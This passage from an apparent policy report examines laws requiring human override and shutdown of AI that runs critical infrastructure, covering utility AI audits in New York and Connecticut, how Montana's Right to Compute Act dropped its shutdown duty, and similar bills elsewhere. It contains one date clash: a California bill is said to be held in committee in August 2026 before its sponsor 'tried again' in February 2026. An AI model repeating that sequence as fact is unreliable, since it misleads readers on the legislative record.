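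A buyer has more control because it can refuse to pay until the override works. The city could put the adequacy checklist into the contract and hold back part of each year's fee until the system passes. To change the designer's choice, it would have to hold back more than $2.9 million, or more than $5.8 million if the test detected only half of all token overrides. Copying Article 14's wording into the contract would reward the designer just for documenting an override, because the article sets no test.

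Small towns may not have the staff to write or run such tests. They could buy jointly, or use a larger city's test results for the same product.

### Audits of utilities' AI

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electricity, gas and water utilities to report on their use of AI. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, they had 60 days to list every use and disclose their policies, procedures and protocols. The commission was worried about risks including misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and said it would compare the procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI.

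WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that the utilities must report twice a year and that the commission will use the information to decide what rules it needs. The inventory is a sensible start, because a regulator can't check overrides on systems it doesn't know about. For now, though, a utility can do well in the audit by having a good written procedure. The commission could change this by asking for the date of the last drill, how long staff took to reach the fallback and how many simulated faults they missed.

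WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, who represents utility customers, have petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review. The review would cover the level of human oversight for each AI system and the role of outside vendors. Tong said the extent of utilities' AI use isn't public. A utility can simply declare a level of oversight, so the regulator would still need evidence from tests.

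### How Montana dropped its shutdown duty

In January 2025, Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced a bill in Montana that would have required a working override. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), or SB 212, was mainly meant to stop government from restricting people's use of computers and AI. But as introduced, it also required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The version the legislature enacted in April requires only a risk management policy.

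| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls critical infrastructure, wholly or partly | Only "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one |
| Disabling the AI | The operator must be able to do it and return to human control | No requirement |
| Fallback | The policy must include one, plus a plan for running the facility without the AI | No requirement |
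| Testing and review | The operator must test the policy and review it every year | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | The operator must implement it | The operator must develop a "reasonable" one after deploying the system, and consider a recognised framework |

The first draft had weaknesses too, because it didn't tie the "reasonable" time to the time to harm or require the override to be independent of the AI. Still, an inspector could have tested compliance by asking an operator to switch the AI off and keep the water running.

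The enacted law sets no deadline for writing a policy, so a water company can start using an AI controller with no override and write its policy later. Nobody has to test, publish or file the policy, and the Act has no penalty for failing to write one. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeats the enacted wording, including a reference to an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard for AI, apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001.

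The narrower definition may exempt some controllers altogether. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define a consequential decision but excludes many routine tasks. An operator could argue that moving a valve by a few percentage points is a "narrow procedural task".

Another change could make the duty harder to restore. The Act allows government to restrict private computing only for a "compelling" interest, and it lists examples. The original list included ensuring that AI-controlled infrastructure could be shut down and returned to human control. The enacted list refers to a risk management policy instead. The list isn't exhaustive, so a city could still argue that requiring an override from a private water company serves a compelling interest, but it would have to persuade a court without that example in the Act.

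Zolnikov requested the change himself. *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) reports that a Senate committee passed the amended bill on 25 February 2025. The Senate approved it 50 to 0 and the House 61 to 38. All but three of the Democrats who voted in the House opposed it. The governor signed it on 16 April.

The amendment published by the Montana Legislature gives no reason for deleting the duty, and Zolnikov's comments elsewhere are about AI laws in general. He told Pluribus News that most states were going in the wrong direction because of "fear-mongering", which was unfair to business. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reports that the bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board he serves. The duty may have been deleted because it would have imposed a new cost on businesses, which seems at odds with such a bill, or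 to spare operators duplicate rules, as the sentence about federal plans suggests. Both explanations are guesses.

In the same session, both chambers voted unanimously to prohibit anyone from remotely activating a "kill switch" in a person's car or device without a court order, with some exceptions. The two positions don't conflict, because that bill protects owners from others stopping their equipment, while the deleted duty would have ensured that operators could stop their own AI.

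Some accounts still describe the law as if the duty had survived. Western Montana News reported that the newly signed law required a shutdown mechanism. A year later, Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) recommended the law to Michigan partly on the grounds that it required a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review, but neither is in the code. A legislator in another state who relied on these accounts might think Montana had shown that a shutdown duty is compatible with a right to compute.

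### Similar bills in 2026

Most of the right-to-compute bills that followed were based on Montana's weaker version. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would require a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure, but would not require the operator to be able to disable the AI. It is somewhat stricter than Montana's law because the operator would have to implement the policy, before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards, and the policy would have to conform to a recognised framework. The bill repeats the mistaken "4200" for the ISO standard. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* records that a House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026.

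New Hampshire's bill went less far. According to NH Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026), it mentioned a risk management policy for AI-controlled infrastructure as an example of a compelling government interest. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from a network of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, uses the same example. Citing such a policy as a good reason to regulate doesn't oblige an operator to write one. Legislators sent the New Hampshire bill for further study, and it didn't become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). South Carolina also has a bill, which the Mackinac Center describes as apparently modelled on Montana's.

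California's legislature considered a stronger approach in SB 833, which would have required human oversight of AI that state agencies use to operate critical infrastructure. The bill passed the state Senate 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), but CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows that it was held in committee on 13 August 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011, which would require human oversight of AI in electricity and gas networks. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the new bill would put humans in the loop for high-risk decisions. It would reward designers for building a working override only if the state also checked that those people could change the outcome.

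The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, is aimed at the developers of the most powerful AI systems, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would probably not cover a small model that runs a town's pumps, even if a fault could flood the town's streets.
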